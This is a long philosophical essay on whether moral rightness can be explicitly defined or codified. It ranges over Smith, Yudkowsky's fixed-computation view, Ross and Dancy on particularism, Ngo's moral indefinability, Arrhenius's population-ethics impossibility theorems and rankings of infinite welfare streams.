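Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), argued that definitions like Jackson's lose too much when variables replace the moral words. He illustrated the problem with colours. Red things look red to normal people in good light, green things look green, and so on. If variables replaced all the colour words in these statements, nobody could work out which variable had replaced "red".

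The same thing can happen with moral words. Take these platitudes about justice and kindness:

- Just acts are usually right, and so are kind acts.
- Some just acts are not kind, and some kind acts are not just.
- People who believe that an act is just are usually more willing to do it, and so are people who believe that it is kind.
- People find it hard to choose between a just act and a kind one.

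Swapping "just" and "kind" leaves every statement on the list true. On Lewis's version of the method, the two words would then refer to nothing, because there are two ways to match them to properties. Jackson and Pettit's formula requires only that some properties fit, so any act that was either just or kind would count as both.

Adding that the just act is right when justice and kindness conflict would not break the tie. Kindness and justice could still swap places if a standard that puts kindness first took the place of rightness. The two standards would imply opposite verdicts for a judge deciding whether to spare a frightened first offender, and he could not use the platitudes to choose between them.

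Jackson's input clauses offer a reply. The statement "A judge who gives a frightened first offender the usual sentence is just but not kind" becomes false if "just" and "kind" change places, because the description of the judge's act stays the same. Lewis made a similar point about scientific theories. John Winnie had announced a proof that no such theory could fit only one set of things, and Lewis answered that the proof let some of the old words change what they apply to. He thought scientists could reasonably hope for a unique fit if the old words were held fixed. He added that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several sets of things, but more likely to fit none.

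So a list with plenty of input clauses can prevent words like "just" and "kind" from changing places. It is less effective at separating properties that differ only slightly. To separate two standards that differ only over cases like the medical researcher's, the list would need input clauses about those cases, and people do not agree on the verdicts.

Smith turned to a different kind of analysis, on which right acts are, roughly, those we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. He accepted that this analysis still uses a normative word, "rational". In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he concludes that his earlier book was wrong about what makes desires for things for their own sake open to rational criticism, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

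### Yudkowsky's fixed computation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, presents a view much like Jackson's, but bases it on what goes on in a person's mind rather than on a shared theory. He begins with a child tied to railway tracks and a switch that will stop the train. If we should flip the switch, we should also pull a string that flips it, and press a button that pulls the string. A simple planning machine could work this way by labelling the outcomes in which the child lives, passing the label back to whatever leads to them, and carrying out whichever available actions have the label. For this machine, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living".

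Yudkowsky thinks that when people say "right", the word stands for a large computation. It takes into account whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other things. It also includes the moral arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them, so her present values only approximate what is right, and she can be wrong about it. She uses the computation constantly, but she can't write it down, because it is too large and she doesn't know what is in it, just as she can't list the neurons in her brain.

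To explain how a word could stand for something its users can't state, Yudkowsky imagines a brain that automatically tags every group of objects with the remainder when their number is divided by five. A group of 17 would look "2-ish", just as a group of 2 would, because 17 is three fives with two left over. People with such brains might have a word for each of the five ways a group can look, and use these words correctly without knowing how to count. It is a fact that 17 objects are 2-ish and not 3-ish, because there is a definite way to compute the answer, even though the remainder is not an extra physical feature of the group, as electric charge might be.

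This shows that a word can have an exact standard behind it even if nobody can define the word, but not that "right" has one. We already know that remainders have an exact definition, which mathematicians can write in a line, but Yudkowsky still needs to establish that there is a definite computation for rightness.

He also has to explain why rightness doesn't simply follow our wishes. Suppose someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. Killing would not thereby become right. Yudkowsky accounts for this with a distinction between two kinds of function, illustrated with the word "sexy". A two-place function takes a person who admires and a person to admire, and its answer depends on both. A one-place function has one particular sense of attraction built in and takes only the person to admire. Yudkowsky thinks that "right" works like the one-place function:

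| | What one supplies | After the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Two-place "right" | A person and an act | Killing may become right for you |
| One-place "right" | An act | Killing is still wrong |

After taking the pill you might kill people, but you would no longer be acting on the standard that "right" stands for now.

Yudkowsky's answer to Moore relies on the same idea. If we ask why happiness is good and replace "good" with what it stands for, we get something like "Why does happiness match happiness, survival, justice, individuality and so on?" He compares this to asking why 4 = 4, rather than why 2 + 2 = 4. If we could write out the whole computation and ask whether it is right, we would be asking whether a thing is identical to itself. The question seems open only because "that big computation" and "right" refer to the same thing in different ways, and we can't see that it is the same thing.

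This is a reasonable explanation of how a correct definition could seem open to doubt, but it can't show that any definition is correct. A rival who thought "right" stood for a different hidden computation could explain that doubt equally well. Moore's defenders could add that a person shown the complete computation might still wonder whether to follow it. Yudkowsky would say that she could only wonder by using the computation itself, since it also determines what she counts as a good argument.

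### Relativism and disagreement

Critics have often called Yudkowsky's view relativism, but it differs from simple relativism, on which an act is right for a person or a society if they approve of it. On his view, if we had grown up with a murderer's values, we might have used "right" for a different computation, but murder would still not have been right. Similarly, if people had chosen a longer bar as the standard metre, they would have used "metre" for a different length, but no table would have been any longer or shorter.

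The comparison also raises a worry about the view, since we could have called a different length a metre without making a mistake. If a person with a murderer's computation says "Murder is right", his statement may be true in his sense of the word. We can say that murder is wrong and that he doesn't care about what is right, but we can't show by any neutral standard that he should use our computation instead of his. Yudkowsky accepts this. He thinks no argument could move every possible mind, such as one that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. He denies that this gives us any reason to care less about saving lives.

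Horgan and Timmons, who devised Moral Twin Earth, turned their objection against Jackson's view in 2009. They called the view chauvinistic because it builds human folk morality into the idea of morality. Elliott and Isserow reply, much as Merli did, that people can really disagree without meaning the same thing by their words. They contrast people who use moral words much as we do, to decide how to live together, with people who call an act "right" only if it involves a lot of cardiovascular exercise. We seem to disagree with the first group about what to do, but the second group seems to be talking only about exercise. As on Moral Twin Earth, though, a real disagreement doesn't provide a single definition that both sides share.

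Yudkowsky hopes that the computations of different human beings largely agree. If three people find a pie, each is likely to think of dividing it into thirds. If one of them is a psychopath who wants the whole pie, Yudkowsky says, that doesn't change what is fair. He relies on the psychological unity of humankind, the idea that people's minds share the same basic design. He thinks two people who argue about what is right may be much closer to agreement than they seem, and that they might agree if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think, though he accepts that they might not.

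The shared design of human minds is good evidence that people's computations overlap, but much weaker evidence that they are identical, as one exact definition for everybody would require. Two people's computations could agree in 99 cases out of 100 and differ in one like the researcher's, where people most want an answer. There might instead be a separate exact definition for each person, or a common part that settles only some questions.

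Even one person's computation might not be definite. Suppose a woman would accept whichever of two arguments she heard first, one for strict duties to her family and one for helping strangers, and then reject the other. Then "the arguments that would move her" lead to different results depending on their order. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that her ideal morality exists only to the extent that extending her values in this way is coherent. He also describes the computation as stable "more or less", so the definition of "right" may be only approximate.

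It is also hard to tell which moral judgments are mistakes. If a tired brain tags a group of 17 as 3-ish, we call this an error because we already know the brain is computing remainders. With rightness, we know only what people say and do and some facts about how their minds work. When a person makes an exception to a rule, the exception might be an error or part of her computation. Until someone can tell which, her verdicts fit more than one standard of rightness.

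## Whether the rules and their exceptions can ever be listed in full

If people's moral verdicts come from a standard that they can't state, someone might still recover it bit by bit, by writing down their rules and adding each exception as it turns up. The best-known list of rules is in W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good*. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, groups Ross's duties under six headings:

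- duties that come from one's own past acts, namely keeping promises and making up for wrongs
- duties that come from what other people have done, such as gratitude
- justice
- helping others
- improving oneself
- not harming others

Ross called these "prima facie" duties. A promise to do something always counts in favour of doing it, but another duty may count for more. Ross did not claim that his list was complete, and he gave no formula for weighing the duties against each other. He suggested that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them, but he mostly left conflicts to judgment. So two people could accept the whole list and still disagree about whether the medical researcher should treat the man in front of her.

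### What ten features would cost

Suppose that only ten features of an act ever matter morally, such as breaking a promise or saving a life, and that each is either present or absent. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases.

An additive theory turns a list like Ross's into a formula. It gives each feature a weight, which is negative if the feature counts against an act, and it counts an act as right (meaning permissible) if the total reaches some threshold. Put xᵢ = 1 if the act has feature i and xᵢ = 0 if it doesn't, and write wᵢ for the weight of feature i and t for the threshold:

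*An act is right if and only if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₁₀x₁₀ ≥ t.*

These eleven numbers settle all 1,024 cases. Weights and a threshold can also handle verdicts that reverse repeatedly as we learn more. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe an act that seems wrong because it breaks a promise, right once we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again once we learn that many more people died as a result. If these features have weights of −3, +10 and −50, and the threshold is 0, the total goes from −3 to +7 to −43, so the theory gives the same three verdicts without listing any exceptions.

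A bare list would record a separate verdict for each of the 1,024 cases, so it could fit any of the 2^1,024 possible sets of verdicts. That number has 309 digits, while additive theories can fit fewer than 10²⁴ of the sets. But a bare list would not explain why any act is right, and someone who had filled in 1,023 entries could not use them to work out the last one.

If the ten features are descriptive, even the bare list is technically an explicit definition, because someone could write "An act is right if and only if it is an instance of case 3, or case 8, or ..." until every right case was included. People who look for a definition usually want something more like "An act is right if and only if no alternative would cause less pain". True or not, this definition picks out right acts by one thing they all share, and it would still apply if acts turned out to have an eleventh feature.

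### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known moral particularist, someone who doubts that morality depends on principles. His main argument is that a feature of an act has no fixed weight and can count for the act in one case and against it in another, a view he calls the holism of reasons.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy begins with an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. You then have no reason at all to believe that it is red, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it may count in its favour if you want to protest against a law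 that meddles in private life. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, recounts another of Dancy's examples. If you borrow a book, you normally have a reason to return it to the lender, but you no longer have that reason if you learn that the book is stolen.

Ross and Dancy can agree that Cephalus should not return the weapons to his mad friend. Ross would say that Cephalus still has a duty to return them, but that a stronger duty outweighs it. Dancy could say that having borrowed them is no reason to return them in this case. Both explanations lead to the same verdict, so the verdict can't show which of them is right, and an additive theory can reproduce it.

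Some verdicts, however, don't fit any additive theory. Richard Holton, in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), gives the example of a compost heap, whose worms die if it becomes too acid or too alkaline. Suppose for simplicity that a heap always leans one way or the other. Then alkaline material is good for an acid heap and bad for an alkaline one, and the reverse holds for acid material. Let m be the weight of "the material is alkaline", h the weight of "the heap is alkaline", and t the threshold for a good addition:

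- Acid material is bad for an acid heap, so 0 < t.
- Alkaline material is good for an acid heap, so m ≥ t.
- Acid material is good for an alkaline heap, so h ≥ t.

It follows that m + h ≥ 2t, which is more than t. So the theory implies that alkaline material is good for an alkaline heap, even though the material would kill the worms.

One more number solves the problem. Let m, h and t all be 1, and subtract 2 whenever the material and the heap are both alkaline. The totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as they should be. A gardener could also remember to add acidic material to an alkaline heap and alkaline material to an acidic one. Holton thinks it would be ridiculous to conclude that no finite set of principles governs composting just because the same material can be good for one heap and bad for another.

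Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued in the same way that holism is compatible with codifying morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports their example of Kant, who believed in strict principles but arguably accepted holism. He thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only when the act and the happiness are consistent with the moral law. Dancy replied that if holism is true, any exceptionless principles would be "cosmic accidents". But if goodness were the same thing as non-malicious pleasure, it would be no accident that malicious pleasure is never good. McKeever and Ridge seem to be right, and holism alone is no evidence that people can't list the rules.

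Holism affects how long the list may have to be. Ten features form 45 pairs, so a theory that gives every pair its own adjustment needs 56 numbers instead of 11. Adding adjustments for the 120 trios brings the total to 176. If every combination needs its own adjustment, the theory needs 1,024 numbers, as many as the bare list.

| | Ten features | Eleven features |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 11 numbers | 12 numbers |
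| Weights and pairs | 56 numbers | 67 numbers |
| Every combination, or a bare list | 1,024 entries | 2,048 entries |

Describing each feature more carefully might avoid the need for adjustments. Enjoyment counts in favour of an act, but sadistic enjoyment doesn't, so perhaps the feature that matters is non-sadistic enjoyment. Garrett Cullity, in his half of the same work, doubts that this would be enough, since people can also enjoy watching a disaster or destroying things for no reason. He suspects that the only brief way to cover every exception is to say "innocuous" or "morally permissible" enjoyment. That principle may well have no exceptions, but only because a moral word rules them out, as "justly" did in the Stoic rule about returning deposits.

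### Whether the exceptions ever run out

If moral rightness depends on a finite number of yes-or-no features, a complete list of rules and exceptions is possible in principle, however long. So philosophers who think that nobody could codify morality must hold that there is no limit to the relevant features or to their effects on one another. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) describes particularists as holding that nobody can state in finite terms when a feature gives us a reason, or how several reasons combine.

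One argument that the rules and their exceptions can't be listed in full is that the exceptions have exceptions of their own. Killing is wrong, but not in self-defence, unless the defender uses far more force than he needs, and so on. Whatever principle we try, it seems we can imagine a further feature that would reverse the verdict. Holton thinks particularists should conclude that no finite set of finite principles would let us deduce the correct verdict on every fully described act. They can't deny that an infinite list of every possible act and its verdict would be correct, because they accept supervenience, the thesis that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some descriptive respect.

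A rule can have endless exceptions even when a short standard determines all of them. The rule that odd numbers greater than 1 are prime has infinitely many exceptions, starting with 9, 15, 21 and 25. But they all follow from the definition of a prime as a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. A utilitarian likewise expects endless exceptions to "Keep your promises" and can derive all of them from a one-sentence principle. Particularists would have to show that no finite set of principles accounts for every exception, and they can't do that by imagining cases one at a time.

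*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) asks what a kind person knows. She can't simply be gentle with people's feelings, because sometimes what matters is that somebody else has a right, and she has to notice this too. McDowell concluded that a virtuous person has a single, complex sensitivity to what situations require. He thought that if she tried to reduce her outlook to rules, however subtle, she would sooner or later meet a case in which following them mechanically struck her as wrong. This could happen without her changing her mind, because the rules might never have captured what she thought.

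McDowell also held that when courage requires someone to stay, a brave person doesn't weigh the danger against staying, and that the danger is then no reason to leave at all. A formula could accommodate this with one adjustment that gives danger no weight in such cases.

McDowell challenged the common assumption that a kind person must be following some rule because her judgments would otherwise be inconsistent. He used an example of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, in which a man who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The man's earlier answers fitted our rule perfectly, so they could not have proved that a mechanism in his mind was applying it. McDowell thought that if we can trust people to go on adding 2 without first finding such a mechanism, we shouldn't demand one before we trust a kind person's judgment. This weakens one reason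 for expecting a moral formula, but it can't show that morality has none, because the argument works equally well for adding 2, which has an exact formula.

### Whether right acts share a pattern

McDowell suggested elsewhere that the acts to which a moral word applies may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without moral words. Philosophers call this shapelessness. In Margaret Little's example, kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a doctor who causes pain with a needle in the spine is not being cruel. She thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts share without using the idea of cruelty.

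In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen distinguishes two senses of shapelessness. The weaker is that someone can understand "cruel" without knowing of any descriptive pattern that unites cruel acts. People could still discover a definition later, as they discovered that water is H2O. The stronger is that no such pattern exists, which would rule out an informative definition. Väyrynen found no direct argument for the stronger claim, since McDowell had argued only that supervenience is compatible with it. Väyrynen adds that what Little noticed isn't peculiar to morality, since it also seems impossible to say what painful experiences have in common without using the idea of pain.

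Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that right acts must share a pattern, because otherwise nobody could learn the word "right". Each of us has met only a few of the endlessly many possible right acts, yet we can apply the word to new ones. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reconstructs their argument, we could do this only by picking up on something that right acts have in common, and a true statement connecting that common element with rightness would be a moral principle.

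In the ten-feature example, if somebody had chosen all the verdicts by tossing a coin, a child who had learned 100 of them would have no basis for predicting the other 924. Real children do learn to judge new cases, so their parents' verdicts can't be random.

Dancy replied that people could learn from typical examples instead. Birds typically fly and have feathers and wings. Penguins can't fly, and some chicks have no feathers, but we recognise both as birds because they have enough of the typical properties. Perhaps we recognise right acts in the same way. However, having "enough of the typical properties" is itself a pattern. If some properties matter more than others, that pattern is the additive theory, with weights and a threshold. So on Dancy's account, right acts needn't all share one feature, but they might still fit a formula.

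Furlan's better reply is that a pattern can be useful without being exact. Nearly all crows are black, which teaches us a good deal but doesn't define crows. People might learn "right" from trends that hold in most of the cases they meet, even if no formula holds in all of them. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, also concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not refuted shapelessness. Their argument does make it very unlikely that familiar verdicts are patternless, but it is much weaker evidence about cases like the medical researcher's, where people who learned the word in the same way give different answers.

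McKeever and Ridge go further than Jackson, Pettit and Smith. They argue that a practically wise person can get moral questions right in a wide range of new situations, and that the best explanation is that she has absorbed a manageable set of exceptionless principles. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) quotes their claim that these principles would "codify all of morality". But we don't know that anyone is that wise. People who are reliable in ordinary life may go wrong in unprecedented situations, and if so, they need not have absorbed a complete set of principles.

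### Principles with escape clauses

Holton thinks that particularists can keep principles. He suggests that each true verdict may follow from some finite set of true principles, even though no single finite set yields them all. He compares this with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms lets us deduce every truth of arithmetic and no falsehoods, but mathematicians can still prove theorems.

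Holton's difficulty is that adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid. If "This is a killing" and "Killing is wrong" prove that an act is wrong, then the news that it was done in self-defence can't undo the proof. So Holton builds an escape clause into the principle and adds a matching premise:

1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and that's it, then it is wrong.
3. That's it.
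4. So this is wrong.

"That's it" means that no further facts and moral principles overturn the argument. If the killing was in self-defence, and killing in self-defence is permissible, then premise 3 is false.

Holton's account is plausible as a description of how people justify their verdicts to one another, and the clause isn't empty, since two people can disagree about whether premise 3 is true. But the clause can't be part of an explicit definition of "right" unless someone can say in descriptive terms which further facts would matter, and that would mean listing the remaining principles. A utilitarian also has to assume that she has counted all the pleasures and pains, but she can say what kind of fact she is counting. Holton accepts that his principles are of little use for finding out what is right.

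Väyrynen notes that principles of the form "All else equal, acts with this feature are wrong" could be true even if wrong acts share no descriptive pattern. Such hedged principles are hard to object to, but like Ross's list, they don't settle whether to keep a promise when keeping it would hurt someone, because all else is then not equal.

### A code as long as the tax code

Furlan's defence of uncodifiability is mainly about medical ethics, where many people work from four principles popularised by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respecting patients' autonomy, helping them, not harming them, and justice. Because these principles are vague and can conflict, their defenders make them more specific. "Respect autonomy", for example, may become a rule to follow the instructions patients gave while they could still decide for themselves.

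Furlan thinks nobody could ever list the rules and their exceptions in full. There may be infinitely many combinations of facts that bear on what is right, and he infers that no finite principles could cover them. This doesn't follow, because the multiplication method children learn at school is finite and covers infinitely many pairs of whole numbers.

His practical argument is more convincing. Whenever two specific rules conflict, someone has to write a more specific one, until ethics looks like the US tax code, which by his count runs to 70,000 pages. Nobody could learn such a code or teach it to children, and people would still need judgment to apply it, so Furlan recommends cultivating judgment instead. That is good advice for doctors. But the tax code is a weak example for his thesis, since people did manage to write it, and a moral code of that length could be a poor decision procedure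 and still be the correct criterion of rightness.

### Vagueness and open texture

The ten-feature example assumed that every act clearly has or clearly lacks each feature. But if one feature is "causes serious pain", some acts will be borderline. An act that is borderline in three features could fall under any of eight entries on the list. If all eight entries have the same verdict, the vagueness doesn't matter. If their verdicts differ, the act may be neither definitely right nor definitely wrong.

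A definition can be correct and still be vague. "An adolescent is a person who is no longer a child and not yet an adult" is a reasonable definition, although nobody becomes an adolescent on a particular day. The definition is unclear about the same cases as the word itself. Someone could similarly define "right" in vague descriptive terms, but that definition would not be exact.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noticed another problem, which he called open texture. A rule can be clear in every case its writers considered and still fail to settle one they didn't. If a town bans vehicles from its park, the ban clearly covers cars, but the council may never have considered a child's pedal car. Hart believed that language makes such gaps unavoidable and that applying rules will always take some discretion. In the ten-feature example, such a gap is like discovering an eleventh feature, for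 which the list has no entries.

Legislators often deal with vagueness by choosing a cut-off, such as a voting age of 18. Moral theorists could do the same, and the result would be precise. But if someone asked why causing a certain amount of pain is permissible and causing slightly more is not, the best answer might be that the line had to go somewhere.

### Moral indefinability

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks we can't avoid compromises like this. He uses the name "moral indefinability" for the view that no ethical theory can be simple, precise and non-arbitrary and also give acceptable answers to every moral dilemma. For example, a theory with ten weights and a threshold would be simple and precise, but would probably contradict some verdicts we are unwilling to give up. We could keep every verdict by listing them all, but the list would be far from simple.

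Ngo gives the example that most people think killing a child is terrible and deciding not to have one is fine, even when the two lead to roughly the same outcome. But many also think human extinction would be terrible whether it happened because everyone died or because people stopped having children. A theory could use one principle for families and another for the whole species, but it would have to switch between them at some number of lives, and any number would look arbitrary. Ngo also mentions theorems showing that several attractive principles about the size and happiness of populations can't all be true.

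Ngo is particularly wary of theories on which we should maximise something. Someone who wanted only to maximise happiness would kill everybody who was less than perfectly happy, if she could replace them with people who were. Ngo thinks utilitarians are right to want lots of good things, and that we can pursue them without maximising them. To do so, he relies on a loose idea of welfare that balances pleasure with what people prefer. He would rather have a theory that is sometimes vague or gives no answer than abandon his strongest intuitions.

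Ngo doesn't present this as a proof, and a handful of dilemmas can't show that no future theory will handle them all. His view also depends on what people find acceptable. Some utilitarians accept that the surgeon in Transplant should kill one patient to save five, and if they are right, the answer that others find unacceptable is correct. Ngo suspects that the disagreement is about whether moral claims are more like facts or more like tastes. People don't expect a simple, exact theory of which foods they enjoy, and they wouldn't give up a favourite food because it didn't fit the theory. But if there are moral facts, some of our firmest verdicts may be mistaken, and a theory that contradicts them could still be true.

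## What mathematical theorems show

Ngo's dilemmas don't rule out a better theory. A mathematical proof sometimes can, by showing that no theory meets certain conditions. Most such proofs are about which outcomes are better, not which acts are right, so they matter for a definition of "right" only if rightness depends on a ranking of outcomes. Utilitarians think it does, and even Ross, who counted helping others among our duties, would need to know which outcomes are better when no other duty is at stake.

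### Plausible conditions that conflict

Some choices affect how many people will ever live, as well as how well off they will be. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six theorems about ranking the outcomes of such choices, and *Reconstructing Arrhenius* sets out which conditions each theorem uses. One of them uses four:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, then the equal population is better.
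- Dominance Addition: making everybody better off and adding extra people whose lives are worth living does not make an outcome worse.
- Inequality Aversion: for any group of well-off people, there is some larger number of badly off people such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the same welfare, at a given level in between.
- Quality: some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.

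The Quality condition rules out what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

Suppose that Quality holds for a population of 1,000 people with a welfare of 100, and that lives with a welfare of 1 to 3 are barely worth living. Compare four outcomes:

| Outcome | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
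|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| B | 1,000 at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,101,000 | 1.1 |
| C | 1,001,000 at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 |
| D | 1,001,000 at 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 |

By Quality, A is at least as good as D. By Egalitarian Dominance, D is better than C. By Inequality Aversion, C is at least as good as B (if a million extra people are too few for this, we can add more). So A is better than B. But by Dominance Addition, B is no worse than A, because the original thousand are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. Therefore, no ranking satisfies all four conditions.

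Each condition looks like a sound rule of thumb, and ordinary choices rarely bring them into conflict. The theorem does not determine which one to give up. Utilitarians who compare totals reject Quality and prefer D to A, while those who compare averages reject Dominance Addition and prefer A to B. Both rankings are exact, so exact rankings are possible, but the theorem shows that every ranking, exact or not, must contradict something that most people find obvious. For someone who uses Lewis's method, this means that no property could fit all our platitudes if these four conditions are among them. People who dropped different conditions might reach different definitions of "right".

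Some philosophers have tried to avoid impossibility theorems by denying that anyone can measure welfare precisely enough to compare averages. Arrhenius responded in *An impossibility theorem in population axiology with weak ordering assumptions* with a theorem that assumes much less about measurement. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (2011), he also replaced the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker condition that he thought people would find more convincing.

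Another condition in that theorem is, roughly, that large gains for enough people can make up for a slight loss to one person, however badly off he already is. Simon Knutsson rejects conditions like this because he thinks it would be immoral to make happy people happier at the expense of someone who is suffering. He therefore does not regard the theorems as a problem for his view. The theorem also assumes that a finite number of slight steps leads from any level of welfare to any other. Someone who denies this can satisfy all the conditions by ranking the best things in life above any quantity of lesser ones, though similar conditions may still conflict when applied to risky choices.

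Arrhenius (2009) argued that the same conflicts affect moralities as well as rankings of outcomes, so philosophers who don't base rightness on outcomes may not avoid them. But the conflicts may not matter much in practice. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?* considers whether all the rival rankings favour the same climate policy. If they do, a government could know that the policy was right without knowing which ranking was correct.

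### Rankings that nobody can write down

If the future is finite, a utilitarian can add up everyone's welfare under each policy and compare the totals. If it never ends, the totals may be infinite. Suppose that under one policy odd-numbered generations have good lives and even-numbered generations have neutral ones, so welfare runs 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on forever. Under another policy the reverse is true, and welfare runs 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. Call these streams of welfare Odd and Even. Both totals are infinite, so we can't use them to tell which policy is better.

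Economists have looked for a ranking of infinite streams that meets four conditions:

- It is complete: given any two streams, either one is better or they are equally good.
- It is transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- It treats generations equally: exchanging the welfare levels of finitely many generations makes no difference.
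- It respects Pareto: a stream is better than another if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off.

Some of these conditions are easy to meet. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020) point out in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* that a ranking on which all streams are equally good treats every generation equally. But such a ranking is useless, and Pareto rules it out. Discounting meets every condition except equal treatment. If each generation counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, Odd is worth about 5.26 and Even about 4.74, but Odd ranks higher only because the discount favours earlier generations. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey thought such favouritism came "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

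Equal treatment covers only finitely many exchanges because otherwise it would conflict with Pareto. With infinitely many exchanges, we could rearrange 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... into 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., since both contain infinitely many ones and zeros. The two streams would then have to be equally good, even though the second is better for the first generation and worse for nobody.

In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a ranking with all four properties exists. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, sketches the proof, which has two steps:

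1. Call one stream better than another if finitely many exchanges can turn it into a stream that is better for some generation and worse for none. For example, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ... is better than 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, ..., because exchanging its first two generations gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, .... This leaves many pairs unranked, including Odd and Even. However we rearrange finitely many generations, each stream remains worse than the other for endlessly many of the rest.
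2. Apply a theorem of Edward Szpilrajn's, which says that any incomplete ranking of this kind can be extended to a complete one.

Szpilrajn's theorem doesn't provide a method for filling the gaps. Its proof uses the Axiom of Choice, the assumption that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way of choosing one member from each, even if nobody can give a rule for choosing. Bertrand Russell illustrated this with infinitely many pairs of shoes and infinitely many pairs of socks. We can choose one shoe from each pair by always taking the left one, but the two socks in a pair are alike, so we have no similar rule for them.

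Zame proved that Svensson could not have avoided the axiom. A weaker axiom, which allows an endless series of choices made one after another, is enough for almost all of formal economics and classical analysis, but not for proving that the ranking exists. Zame showed that any such ranking would involve a set so irregular that mathematicians cannot consistently assign it a size. The logician Robert Solovay had already constructed a mathematical universe in which the weaker axiom is true and every set of real numbers has a size, so the ranking does not exist there.

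Zame also concluded that such a ranking cannot be "explicitly described". In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction to Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen state the result more carefully. It is consistent with the standard axioms that no ranking of this kind is definable, which means that no formula of set theory picks one out. So nobody can write down a formula and prove from those axioms that it gives a ranking with all four properties. But a formula might still give such a ranking. If we add an axiom of Kurt Gödel's, also consistent with the standard ones, there is a formula that puts all the real numbers in a definite order, and mathematicians can use that order to fill the gaps by rule.

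The correction also refutes one of Zame's theorems, though the results above still hold. Zame had argued that any such ranking must treat almost all pairs of streams as equally good. He had shown that two sets each contain no part with a positive size, and wrongly inferred that the same was true of the two combined. Greinecker and Nielsen proved that there is a ranking on which two streams are equally good only if finitely many exchanges turn one into the other. Turning Odd into Even takes infinitely many exchanges, so this ranking must put one above the other. The proof doesn't establish which, and some rankings with all four properties put Odd first while others put Even first.

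Suppose someone proposes that an act is right if and only if no alternative leads to a better stream, according to a ranking with these four properties. This apparently explicit definition does not pick out a single standard, because many rankings have the properties and some rank Odd and Even differently. The proposer could insist that one of the rankings is correct and that nobody can say which. The theorems show that an exact standard of this kind is conceivable, but they give no reason to believe in it, and it is hard to see what would make one ranking correct.

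A simpler solution is to stop requiring completeness. One incomplete ranking, known as overtaking, compares running totals. Stream x is better than stream y if, from some generation onwards, x's running total stays ahead of y's by at least some fixed amount. In symbols:

*x is better than y if and only if lim inf (x₁ − y₁ + x₂ − y₂ + ... + xₙ − yₙ) > 0, as n goes to infinity.*

Overtaking treats generations equally and respects Pareto. If we subtract Even from Odd, the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Odd repeatedly takes the lead and loses it, so under overtaking neither stream is better, and they aren't ranked as equally good either. We can still use overtaking to define "right" in the sense of "permissible": an act is right if and only if no alternative leads to a stream that is better by overtaking. If "welfare" has a descriptive definition, this is an explicit definition of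 "right", and it determines whether each act is right. In a choice between Odd and Even, both are permissible.

Under this definition, a series of permissible choices can leave someone worse off and nobody better off. Suppose a government chooses Odd, then switches to Even, and later switches to a third stream, 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, .... Each switch is permissible, because overtaking doesn't rank Even against either of the other streams. But after both switches, the first generation is worse off than under Odd, and every other generation is just as well off. We would need a further rule about sequences of choices to prevent this.

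### The cost of finding the right act

Even when people can write a definition down, they may be unable to work out what it implies. Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows as the problem gets larger. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, applied their results to moral theories based on consequences, duties and virtues.

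Suppose a charity wants to do the most good and is considering 30 projects. If the value of any combination of projects is the sum of their separate values, the charity only has to check each project once and carry out every one with a positive value. But projects can interfere, for example if two vaccination campaigns need the same nurses. If each combination could have any value, the charity would have to check all 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, combinations, which would take 34 years at one per second. If the order of the projects also matters, the number of possible plans has 33 digits.

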